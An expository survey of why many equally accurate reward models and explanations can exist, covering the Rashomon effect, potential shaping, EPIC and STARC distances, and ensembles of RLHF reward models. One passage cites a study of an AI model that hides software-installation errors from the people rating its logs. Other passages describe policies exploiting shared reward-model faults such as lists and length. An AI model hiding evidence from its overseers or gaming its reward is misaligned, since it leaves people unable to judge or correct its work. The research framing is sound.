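Marx and colleagues' models for the COMPAS data show how misleading it can be to inspect only one model. In their most accurate linear model, being 25 or under added 0.5 points to a person's score, while having five or more prior offences added 16.6. A competing model had the same error on both training and test data and made the same prediction for almost everyone, but it added 10.3 points for being 25 or under. Whether someone concluded that youth matters a lot or hardly at all would therefore depend on which model they read.

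Adding another criterion to break the tie can still leave many models to choose from. Marx and colleagues looked for the good models with the smallest gap in accuracy between African-Americans and other groups, and found 102 that were within 1% of the best on that criterion too. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) describes more general results showing that multiplicity is inevitable when data are finite, and that extra requirements during model selection don't remove it in deep learning.

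### What this does to an inspector's claims

The argument is strongest against the claim that a reward model captures what people want, because the ten comparisons give an inspector no reason to prefer "reward correctness" to "reward length".

Developers can also choose which model gets inspected. Suppose they train 50 reward trees on the same comparisons and show an inspector the one that looks most sensible. The inspector's approval is then weak evidence about people's preferences, because the developers chose the tree because it looked sensible. Marx and colleagues suggest reporting the competing models to guard against this sort of rationalisation.

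Choosing the most sensible tree can still be a good decision. Black and colleagues see the choice among equally accurate models as an opportunity, since developers can pursue other values without giving up accuracy. If the developers know that people want true answers, they should pick the tree that rewards true answers, but they can't cite the comparisons as their reason.

The argument does almost nothing to weaken the claim that a frozen model contains a particular fault. Kalra and Brown's CartPole tree did not use the cart's position, and policies trained on it failed at the edge of the track. The existence of better trees would not change that. Multiplicity does affect how to fix the fault. A new seed might remove a fault that only some good models have, but if they all have it, the developers need different data or a different kind of model. Both of Kalra and Brown's trees for Beam Rider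 misread the yellow flash, which suggests that a new seed alone would not have helped.

The claim that a retrained model would be equally sound is harder to judge, because it depends on which good models the training procedure returns. Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 linear models on the COMPAS data by varying the settings of a standard algorithm. Among the good ones, discrepancy was 7% and ambiguity 10%, well below the 17% and 44% they found by searching every possible linear model. They warn that failing to find multiplicity in such a sample doesn't prove its absence. But for developers who will retrain with the same algorithm, the smaller figures may be more relevant. The larger figures matter for the claim about what people want, because a model that an algorithm rarely finds can still fit the data.

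### Policies that behave identically

In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 neural networks to copy an optimal policy for a simulated taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They changed only the random seed between networks. They then used a model checker, a program that works out every state a policy can reach and how likely it is to get there, and verified that 82 of the networks behaved identically and always finished the five jobs.

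The 82 networks differed in how much they relied on each input. For each network, Gross and colleagues ranked ten inputs by how strongly small changes in them affected the output. Fuel ranked second in some networks and third in others, and the order of the passenger's location and destination also varied. The researchers write that explanations "become underdetermined".

They then gave five of these policies more jobs than in training. With seven jobs, the policies' chances of finishing were 0%, 100%, 0%, 18% and 94%. With nine, none ever finished. Exhaustive checking in the original setting had therefore shown nothing about which policies would cope with slightly more jobs.

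This is strong evidence that identical behaviour can hide differences that matter later, but weaker evidence about explanations. The published rankings differ only modestly, with the same input first every time, and the researchers didn't test whether a policy's ranking predicted how it would fail. Reading all five rankings might not have helped an inspector pick the policy that could handle seven jobs.

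### Several explanations of one network

The discussion so far has assumed that each model has one explanation. That holds for a small decision tree with named inputs, because the questions in the tree are the steps it computes. For a neural network, someone has to work out an explanation, and the same network can have several.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched it for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right output for every input by themselves. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates such as AND and OR. They found 85 circuits with an average of about 536 valid readings each, or 45,543 explanations in all.

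They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that behaved like its steps. They counted a match only when changing a step in the algorithm had the same effect on the output as the corresponding change in the neurons. With only two algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. Most of these explanations are incompatible with one another because they differ on what the network computes along the way or where it does so.

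As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 with the other method. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off after four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

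These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may differ, though they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. They also ask whether an explanation needs to be the only one if it correctly predicts what a network will do and how to change it.

That seems mostly right for inspecting a reward model. To learn whether padding raises the score, an inspector needs an explanation that correctly predicts the scores of padded answers, and can test it by padding some answers. Two equally accurate reward models can score the same answer differently without either contradicting the data. But if two explanations of one frozen model predict different scores for the same answer, at least one of them is wrong. The danger is that an explanation fits every input the inspector tried but fails on inputs the policy later finds.

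A similar problem affects sparse autoencoders, which researchers use on networks far too large to enumerate. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, which people then try to name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that when researchers retrain a sparse autoencoder on the same data with a new seed, often fewer than half of the features stay the same. Common features with clear meanings tend to survive, while rare or context-specific ones vary a lot. This is a problem for inspectors because a harmful rule that applies only in unusual cases is likely to involve these less stable features.

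Barez and colleagues advise researchers to treat the features as one valid way to break down the model's activity. They also advise testing a feature by switching it off or on and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as you would expect from the feature's name. A feature that passes this test is useful evidence about the frozen model, even if another seed would have produced a different dictionary. The same advice applies to the large networks that produce the ratings in ArmoRM and Li's tree.

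### More good models, more chance of a readable one

Multiplicity also helps people who want readable models. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019), later published as *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, argues that a large set of good models is more likely to include a simple one. The set's size is measured by the Rashomon ratio, the share of models in a class that are good.

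Their simplest version treats the simple models as a random sample from a larger class. If a share ρ of the larger class is good and the sample contains m models, the chance that at least one of them is good is about

$$1 - (1 - \rho)^m$$

With 526 simple models and a ratio of 1%, the chance is about 99.5%. With a ratio of 0.1%, it falls to about 41%.

Simple models are not really a random sample, and Semenova and colleagues call the example artificial. They also proved a version that doesn't assume random sampling. If similar models have similar losses and every good complex model has a simple model close to it, then a large enough set of good models must contain several simple ones. Developers usually can't check these conditions, but they can easily compare several standard algorithms on the same data. If the algorithms perform about equally well, the set is probably large and a search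 for a simple model is worth the effort.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) adds that noisy data make a good simple model more likely to exist. This is encouraging for reward models, whose training data are noisy because annotators often disagree. But the paper's measurements cover decision trees and linear models on 19 datasets, and someone still has to supply suitable features for a simple model of text.

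This reply answers the worry that readable reward models must be inaccurate, but it doesn't show that the readable model an inspector sees is the right one. Having many accurate models makes it likely that a simple one exists, but it also means that other models fit equally well. Restricting the search to simple models doesn't remove these alternatives. In the same 19 datasets, a larger share of the simpler models were good, although a simpler class also has fewer models in total.

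### Findings that carry over between models

If every good model worked in its own way, we would learn little about the others by inspecting one. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found that the language models they studied had more in common than that. They tested whether tools built inside one model would work inside another, using 11 models from five families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters.

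The researchers transferred three tools from one model to another. The first was a refusal direction, the difference between a model's average internal state on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Adding it to the model's internal state makes the model refuse harmless requests. The second was a correctness direction, which helps pick the right answer to multiple-choice questions. The third was a probe that tells positive reviews from negative ones. To transfer a tool, they ran both models on the same unlabelled prompts, fitted a linear map from the first model's internal states to the second's, and applied the map to the tool.

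The table shows averages over pairs of models. For refusal and correctness, 100% means the carried tool worked as well as the receiving model's own, and a negative figure means it did worse than using no tool. ARC and TruthfulQA are sets of test questions.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | Correctness, ARC | Correctness, TruthfulQA | Accuracy on reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
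| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions plus prompts like those the tool is for | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| None (the model's own tool) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89.5% |

Random directions recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect, so the success was specific to the tools. For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough to bring average recovery to 102%. Armstrong and colleagues also proved that when two models' internal states are linearly related, a tool transferred from one to the other is wrong only to the extent that the prompts used to fit the map don't cover what the tool measures.

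This is good evidence against the strongest version of the argument from multiplicity, that inspecting one model reveals nothing about any other. It may also make reinspection easier, since developers who retrain a reward model could apply their old tools to the new one and check that they still work. But the researchers tested only linear tools, not circuits or the features of sparse autoencoders, and none of the 11 models was a reward model.

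Two models can also share a concept but reward it differently. The two weighted models from the ten comparisons both use correctness and length, so a tool that detects either feature in one model could work perfectly on the other. The models would still disagree about every short correct answer paired with a long wrong one. To tell them apart, an inspector has to measure how much each model rewards the two features, as well as detect them.

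## The case that many of the differences do not matter

Two reward models can differ on almost every score and still define the same goal. Anyone who counts good models by comparing their scores or rules will then count the same goal many times, which makes the choice between models seem more important than it is.

People who take this view accept that many reward models fit the same comparisons, but argue that only differences that could change the policy's behavior matter, because developers use a reward model to get a policy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) make this precise in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For each kind of data, they work out which reward functions would produce identical data and whether those functions would also lead to identical results in use. When the results would be identical, developers don't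 need to know which function is correct.

### The same goal in different numbers

The simplest harmless change is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. This is like paying someone in cents instead of dollars, which doesn't change how they can earn the most.

Potential shaping is less obvious. Give every state s a number Φ(s), known as its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a to

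$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Without discounting, γ is 1, and the agent gains a state's potential on arriving and loses the same amount on leaving. Over a whole trajectory these gains and losses cancel, except for the potentials of the first and last states. The agent doesn't choose where it starts, and final states must have a potential of 0, so shaping gives no policy an advantage over another.

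Suppose an agent starts at A and has to reach C through either B or D, with no discounting. The original reward gives 1 point for moving from A to B and nothing for any other move. B has a potential of −5, D has a potential of +5, and A and C each have a potential of 0.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | −4 |
| B to C | 0 | 5 |
| Total through B | 1 | 1 |
| A to D | 0 | 5 |
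| D to C | 0 | −5 |
| Total through D | 0 | 0 |

The route through B is 1 point better under both rewards. But someone who read only the shaped reward would think it punishes moving to B, and might reject it. They could also make the opposite mistake, because the right potentials can make a reward that favours D look as if it favours B.

Not every strange rule is harmless shaping. Without discounting, the rewards that shaping adds cancel out whenever the agent returns to a state it has already visited. If an agent can keep collecting a bonus by going in circles or standing still, and the true reward has no such bonus, the difference is more than shaping. The Breakout tree that Kalra and Brown trained fails this test because it gives reward for missing bricks on every frame. Their CartPole tree wasn't harmless either. Shaping the true reward would have left the best policies unchanged from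 every starting position, but policies trained on the tree failed when the cart started at the edge.

### What unlimited comparisons would settle

Under the Bradley-Terry model, each preference probability corresponds to exactly one difference in return, so a 73% preference always means a difference of 1. If people chose this way, unlimited comparisons between all possible trajectories would determine every return, up to a shared constant.

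Skalse and colleagues proved that this leaves the rewards for single steps undetermined in two ways. They can differ by potential shaping in which all starting states have the same potential, and they can differ on transitions that the agent can never reach. Neither difference affects which policies are best in that environment. In the example, both versions of the reward predict that a person will prefer the route through B 73% of the time, and no number of comparisons between complete routes could distinguish them.

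Comparisons between shorter clips could distinguish the original reward from the shaped one. If people compare a single move from A to B with a single move from A to D, the original reward predicts that 73% will prefer moving to B, and the shaped reward predicts about 0.01%. Skalse and colleagues proved that comparisons between all possible clips, of every length, determine the reward for every transition except impossible ones.

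This matters for the reward trees described earlier, which learned from whole trajectories. An inspector reads the trees' rewards for single steps, which such data determine least. A small tree can't represent most shaped versions of a reward, but that restriction comes from the tree's size, not from people's preferences.

These results depend on people making mistakes. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the best policy takes it. If the prize is 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the best policy refuses it. Someone who never makes a mistake will prefer winning to the safe option, and the safe option to losing, whichever prize is on offer, so their comparisons can't show which policy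 is best.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would occasionally choose the safe outcome over the win, about once in 60,000 comparisons with a prize of 11 and once in 8,100 with a prize of 9. Unlimited data would reveal this difference, but realistic datasets are too small to show it. So two reward models can rank every pair of outcomes the same way without being equivalent.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume unlimited data and people who choose exactly as the model predicts. Knox and colleagues tested the second assumption by collecting human preferences in a simulated delivery task. The usual model, in which people add up the rewards within each clip, predicted those preferences less well than one in which people judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible decisions. So even with unlimited data, a Bradley-Terry fit might not recover the returns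 that people had in mind.

### Choosing the version that is easiest to read

If many rewards express the same goal, an inspector may as well read the clearest. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, built a method for finding it. They take a learned reward r, treat it as a black box, and search for the potentials that make its shaped version as simple as possible. One measure of simplicity is the average size of the rewards:

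$$\min_{\Phi}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big|\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) \,\big|$$

A low value usually means most rewards are close to zero, so a reader can focus on the few that aren't. Another measure adds up the changes between consecutive steps and favours rewards that vary smoothly. No single measure captures everything that makes a reward readable, so Jenner and Gleave suggest producing several versions and letting the user choose.

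In the example with four states, the average size is 0.25 for the original reward and 4.75 for the shaped one, so the method would discard the confusing shaped version. It might not return the original, because a reward that gives the 1 point for the move from B to C instead of the move from A to B has the same average size. A reader could see from either of these two rewards that the route through B is better.

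Jenner and Gleave first tried the method on a 10 by 10 grid where the agent earned 1 point at a goal square and nothing elsewhere. They disguised this reward with several kinds of shaping, including random potentials. In each case the method recovered a reward close to the original.

Rewards learned from preferences were much harder to clean up. On the grid they still looked very noisy after preprocessing, although the goal was sometimes easier to see. In mountain car, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, preprocessing made the learned rewards significantly simpler but left some noise. Since preprocessing had removed the shaping from shaped versions of the true reward, Jenner and Gleave concluded that the remaining noise probably reflected real errors.

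Some of the complexity in these reward models was shaping, but much of it was not, which counts against any general claim that differences between learned rewards are harmless. The evidence comes from two small tasks with computer-generated preferences, so it is a poor guide to how much of the complexity would be shaping in other settings.

Equivalent rewards can also affect training differently. Shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, but it can make them easier or harder for a training algorithm to find. Developers who inspect the simplified reward but train on the original may therefore get a policy they didn't expect.

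### Measuring only the differences that matter

Instead of simplifying each reward, developers can measure how far apart two rewards are while ignoring the harmless differences. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance of this kind, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Developers calculate it in four steps:

1. Choose a distribution over states, another over actions, and a set of transitions on which to compare the rewards, called the coverage distribution.
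2. Convert each reward to a standard form that cancels potential shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where S, S′ and A are random states and actions drawn from the chosen distributions.

3. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over the coverage distribution. Correlation ignores scale, so this removes the effect of multiplying a reward by a positive number.
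4. Convert the correlation to a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

With all four states equally likely in the example, the original and shaped rewards have the same standard form. The move from A to B gets 0.6875, the move from A to D gets −0.3125, and the other two moves get −0.0625 each. The distance between the rewards is therefore 0.

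EPIC can also reveal differences that watching a policy would miss. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards for a small grid in which the shortest route runs beside a penalised "cliff". Both rewards have the same best policy if every move succeeds, but their EPIC distance is 0.27. If the agent sometimes slips, only one of them makes a detour away from the cliff worthwhile.

They then tested whether EPIC predicts how well policies perform, using a maze where an agent has to get round a wall to reach a goal. They calculated each reward's distance from the true reward on three sets of transitions: from an agent moving at random, from an expert, and from a mixture of the two. The table omits the expert-only distances. The returns are averages over nine training runs, and returns closer to zero are better. In the test maze, the wall is in a different place.

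| Reward | Distance, random behaviour | Distance, mixed behaviour | Return, training maze | Return, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The researchers designed the Mirage reward so that its EPIC distance from the true reward would be misleadingly small. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. An agent moving at random rarely reaches that spot, so Mirage seemed closer to the true reward than the reward learned from preferences did. But a policy trained on Mirage performed badly. EPIC revealed the problem only with the mixed behaviour, which visited the spot often enough.

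In this case, reading the model could work better than measuring it. If Mirage were a small decision tree, the extra reward would be one of its leaves, and an inspector could see it without visiting the spot.

Developers rarely have the true reward to compare with, so Gleave and colleagues suggest using the distance to group learned rewards into clusters, then inspecting one model from a cluster and drawing some conclusions about the others in it. This would make a single inspection more useful, though only for transitions the coverage distribution includes. They also think a large cluster is more likely to be correct, since several methods arrived at a similar result. This agreement is weaker evidence if all the methods learned from the same data, because they may share a mistake.

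### A distance that depends on the environment

EPIC's standard form averages over random pairs of states, including pairs that no possible move connects. To compare the two rewards in the example, it needs a value for moving directly from D to B, which the agent can't do. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that this evaluates a learned reward on inputs unlike its training data, where its values may be inaccurate. It proposes a distance, DARD, that accounts for how the environment works.

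Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) showed in *STARC* that EPIC can give a positive distance between two rewards that rank all policies the same way. EPIC also cancels shaping but counts another kind of harmless change as a real difference. This change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. For example, if an action is equally likely to produce heads or tails, a reward of 10 for heads and 0 for tails is equivalent to a reward of 5 for either.

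STARC distances remove this kind of change as well as shaping, rescale the results to a standard size, and then measure how far apart they are. One way to do the first step is to pick any fixed policy π and calculate

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big]$$

where V^π(s) is the total reward that π can expect from state s onwards, and S′ is the state that the action leads to. If π chooses at random between B and D, both rewards in the example turn into 0.5 for moving to B, −0.5 for moving to D, and 0 for the remaining moves. This version needs no impossible moves, and it happens to be very easy to read.

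The STARC distance between two rewards is 0 exactly when they rank all policies in the same order, and a small distance limits the regret from optimizing one reward instead of the other. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD.

In larger environments, developers have to estimate the distance from samples, which is less reliable. Skalse and colleagues did this for a simulated robot arm. They estimated the distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it at about 0.90, although the correct value was 0. The estimated distance from the true reward was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the opposite of the true reward. The estimates put the rewards in the right order, but developers couldn't have used them to confirm that the shaped version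 was equivalent.

### When a harmless difference becomes harmful

Knox and colleagues show that adding the same constant to every reward can reverse the goal when an episode can end early. In their example, an agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy gets there quickly. If we add 2 to every reward, the agent gains 1 point per step, and the best policy avoids the goal for as long as possible. The total reward for a four-step route changes from −4 to 4, while the total for wandering for ten steps changes from −10 to 10.

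People usually compare clips of equal length, so the constant adds the same amount to both and cancels out, and both rewards fit the comparisons equally well. Adding the constant isn't potential shaping, which requires final states to keep a potential of 0. Knox and colleagues found that, without a correction for this problem, the usual method performed catastrophically in grid tasks that could end early, with both human and computer-generated preferences. Researchers often avoid the problem by making every episode the same length. Comparing trajectories of different lengths would also help, since the constant would no longer cancel.

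The EPIC distance also depends on how developers treat final states. If they include the final state and the zero reward that follows it, the distance between a reward that subtracts a point per step and one that adds a point per step is 1, the largest possible. If they leave the final state out, both rewards are constant, and the standard form turns both into zero everywhere.

Changes in the environment cause a similar problem. Suppose the coin lands on heads only 10% of the time. A reward of 10 for heads and 0 for tails now averages 1, while a reward of 5 for either still averages 5. Rewards learned from demonstrations can differ in this way even with unlimited data. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for data with this kind of ambiguity, the learned reward for an action could have any average value wherever the action's outcome probabilities have changed.

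Trajectory comparisons are safer here, because people can compare a trajectory in which the coin landed on heads with one in which it landed on tails. But comparisons still don't determine the reward for anything the agent couldn't reach during training, and a new environment might make those places reachable.

Another problem arises when people can't see everything the agent does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so people who see only the log must give both cases the same rating. If they think the two cases are equally likely, a reward of 5 for each fits their choices as well as a reward of 0 for not hiding errors and 10 for hiding them. The paper contrasts this with potential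 shaping, which leaves the intended behaviour clear. Here, even developers who know exactly what people saw and believed can't tell from the data whether hiding errors is good or bad.

### One prompt and one answer

Chatbot reward models usually score a complete answer to a prompt, so there are no intermediate steps among which shaping could move the reward. The only change developers can still make without altering any predicted choice is to add a constant to the scores of all answers to a given prompt, and the constant can differ between prompts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) includes a proof that this doesn't change the ideal policy either, even with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

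Inspectors can ignore any rule that depends only on the prompt. If a reward tree adds 2 points to every answer to a medical question, a policy that answers one prompt at a time can't get more of those points by changing its answer. This might not hold in a long conversation where developers add up the scores for each turn, because the policy could score higher by steering the user towards medicine.

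Multiplying every score by a positive number, however, is no longer harmless. With a penalty strength of 0.5, an extra point multiplies an answer's odds by about 7.4. Doubling every score raises that multiplier to about 55 for the same original point. Doubling also changes the predicted preferences, so enough comparisons would determine the correct scale. But EPIC and STARC ignore scale, so two reward models at a distance of 0 by either measure could still train noticeably different chatbots.

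If people follow the Bradley-Terry model and the comparisons cover every pair of answers to every prompt, they determine the reward up to a constant for each prompt. "Reward correctness" and "reward length" differ by more than such a constant, because they rank a short correct answer and a long wrong one in opposite orders, and adding the same amount to both scores can't reverse a ranking. The two models with weights of 3 and 2.8 also differ by more than a constant. They predict that people will choose the correct answer 55% and 45% of the time, respectively. If one of those figures were right, 400 comparisons of that kind, instead of the two in the original data, would identify it about 98% of the time.

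More comparisons don't help if they leave groups of items unconnected. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that Bradley-Terry scores for a fixed set of items are determined up to a single constant only if the comparisons connect all the items. Suppose annotators compare brief answers to a prompt only with other brief answers, and detailed answers only with other detailed ones. Developers could then add 10 points to every detailed answer's score without making the fit any worse, and a policy trained on the new scores would almost always give a detailed answer.

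## Whether equally accurate reward models for language models behave differently

If most differences between equally accurate reward models are harmless, the policies trained on them should behave similarly. Otherwise, developers who choose a reward model by its accuracy could get very different policies by chance. A fair test needs reward models that are equally accurate and differ in only one respect, and few experiments have met both conditions.

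### Changing only the seed

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, came closest, using language models that are small by today's standards. They pretrained T5, a Google design, from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a language model learns from ordinary text before it learns from preference data. The five runs at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. The researchers then trained each of the five models on the same preference data five times, again changing only the seed, which gave them 25 reward models for each task and size.

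The 25 models were about equally accurate. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% (standard deviation 0.8 points) on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and 69.2% (standard deviation 0.6 points) on comparisons of an assistant's replies.

Eisenstein and colleagues then sampled several answers to each prompt and had each reward model pick the best. The table shows how often two of the largest models picked the same answer.

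| Task | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 2 | 86% | 78% |
| Summaries, best of 16 | 57% | 40% |
| Summaries, best of 64 | 43% | 26% |
| Assistant replies, best of 2 | 86% | 81% |
| Assistant replies, best of 16 | 55% | 44% |

The models agreed on the best of 16 responses much more often than the roughly 6% expected if they picked at random. Still, models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time, on both tasks and at all three sizes. Larger models didn't consistently agree more. From the smallest models to the largest, agreement between pairs with different pretraining seeds fell from 45% to 40% on summaries but rose from 41% to 44% on assistant replies.

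Picking different answers is harmless if the answers are equally good, which can be tested by having the other reward models score each model's picks. For the largest models, the average summary scored 0.67. The summary a model picked as the best of 64 scored 2.88 according to that model, 2.63 according to models with the same pretraining seed, and 2.35 according to models with a different one. The models with a different seed still scored the picks far above average, but the improvement they measured was about a quarter smaller than the one measured by the model that made the picks.

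The reward models disagreed more once a policy started training on one of them. Every 2,000 steps, the researchers sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell during training, especially when the penalty for drifting from the starting policy was weak and the two models had different pretraining seeds. Underspecification predicts this pattern, since the policy's summaries were becoming less like the text the annotators had compared.

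### What combining the models fixed

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models and combined the scores in several ways, including taking the mean, the median and the minimum.

They first had to deal with the constant that Bradley-Terry leaves undetermined for each prompt. If one model scores every answer to a prompt 10 points higher than the others do, taking the minimum will always discard its scores. They therefore added a small penalty during training that pushed the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

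The next table shows how often the answer picked by the largest reward models beat an answer from the starting policy. The ensembles use the mean of their members' scores, which usually did as well as any other way of combining them.

| Reward used to pick the answer | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five models, same pretraining seed | 87.3% | 80.5% |
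| Five models, different pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The researchers used a larger reward model to pick the winning answer. It was trained on the same preference data as the smaller models, so it could share their mistakes. They therefore repeated the test with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those comparisons. Both kinds of ensemble again did better than single models, although the difference between the two kinds was not significant on assistant replies.

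Ensembles helped more when a policy was trained on the reward. On the assistant task with the smallest reward models, weakening the penalty from 0.1 to 0.025 cut the average score on the larger model from 1.43 to −0.35 for a policy trained on a single reward model. For a policy trained on an ensemble of five models with different pretraining seeds, the score fell only from 1.51 to 1.22.

But some faults remained because all five models shared them. About 8% of the assistant replies in the preference data were lists, and lists were equally common among preferred and rejected replies. After training, about half of the policy's replies were lists, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members. Policies trained to summarise wrote summaries twice as long and copied longer passages from the original. On a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, the summaries became shorter and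 left out numbers. The researchers' explanation is that a policy can produce text so unlike the training data that every model in the ensemble makes the same error in scoring it.

Ensembles and inspection therefore suit different faults. Averaging weakens a fault that appears in only one of five models, while someone inspecting one of the other four would miss it. A fault that all five share survives averaging, but an inspector can find it in any of them. The preference for lists is one such shared fault, and nobody would have found it by looking at the preference data.

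### "Love" and "freedom"

Developers usually make a reward model by choosing a base model, such as one from Meta's Llama family or Google's Gemma family, and training it further, rather than by pretraining the same language model five times. Base models differ in much more than the seed, so the choice between them could matter more than the choice of seed.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used reward models to score every entry in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary had about 128,000 words and fragments for a Llama-based model and 256,000 for a Gemma-based one. One developer had published both a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model, trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest score to "love", and the Llama-based one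 to "freedom".

The lowest scores differed too. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words about violence, while the Llama-based model gave many of its lowest to fragments of computer code. But both models scored some words for minority groups near the very bottom, a fault an inspector could have found in either one.

The researchers ran the test on ten public reward models and looked for what made two of them rank words alike. Having similar positions on the RewardBench leaderboard mattered far more than having the same base model, with regression weights of 0.69 and 0.05. This seems to favour the view that equally accurate models are much the same, but the two effects are hard to separate with only ten models. The top three models on the list were all built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and the next three on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, so neighbours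 on the leaderboard usually shared a base model.

Models with similar leaderboard ranks could also disagree. In a longer test, the ten models scored more than 7,000 people, things and ideas from Wikipedia. Five gave "Unconditional love" the highest score. The models ranked 17th and 20th, both built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, gave their highest scores to "Sports bra" and "Gödel, Escher, Bach" respectively.

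### Tracing the difference to the base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested the same ten models more systematically. They used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They also used word lists from psychology for two broad kinds of value. "Agency" covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "freedom", and "communion" covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "family".

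When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread, was 0.40 to 0.43 for these effects. If both groups followed bell curves with the same spread, a random value from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

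On average, five of a Gemma-based model's ten highest-scoring words were about communion and none were about agency. For a Llama-based model, 3.7 were about communion and 2.3 about agency. The two families differed moderately in emphasis but didn't have opposite values, since communion words outnumbered agency words in both.

The same pattern was present before any preference training. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, used simply as language models, already differed in the probabilities they gave to these words. The researchers also compared larger models by running the formula for the ideal trained policy backwards. For any two language models π₁ and π₂, there is a reward that would turn the first into the second:

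$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where c(x) is a constant for each prompt. Junk that neither model would ever write can have an enormous ratio, so they weighted the log ratio by the word's average probability under the two models:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Here p and q are the word's probabilities under the first and second models. A word whose probability rises from 10% to 50% scores 0.48, while one that rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion scores almost zero. The researchers compared 21 pairs of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, with up to 70 billion parameters. In every pair, the reward that would turn the Gemma model into the Llama model was higher for "freedom" than for "love", and the gap generally grew with model size.

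### Training on identical data

The ten public models also differed in size, training data and method. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, and none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion. To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference data and settings.

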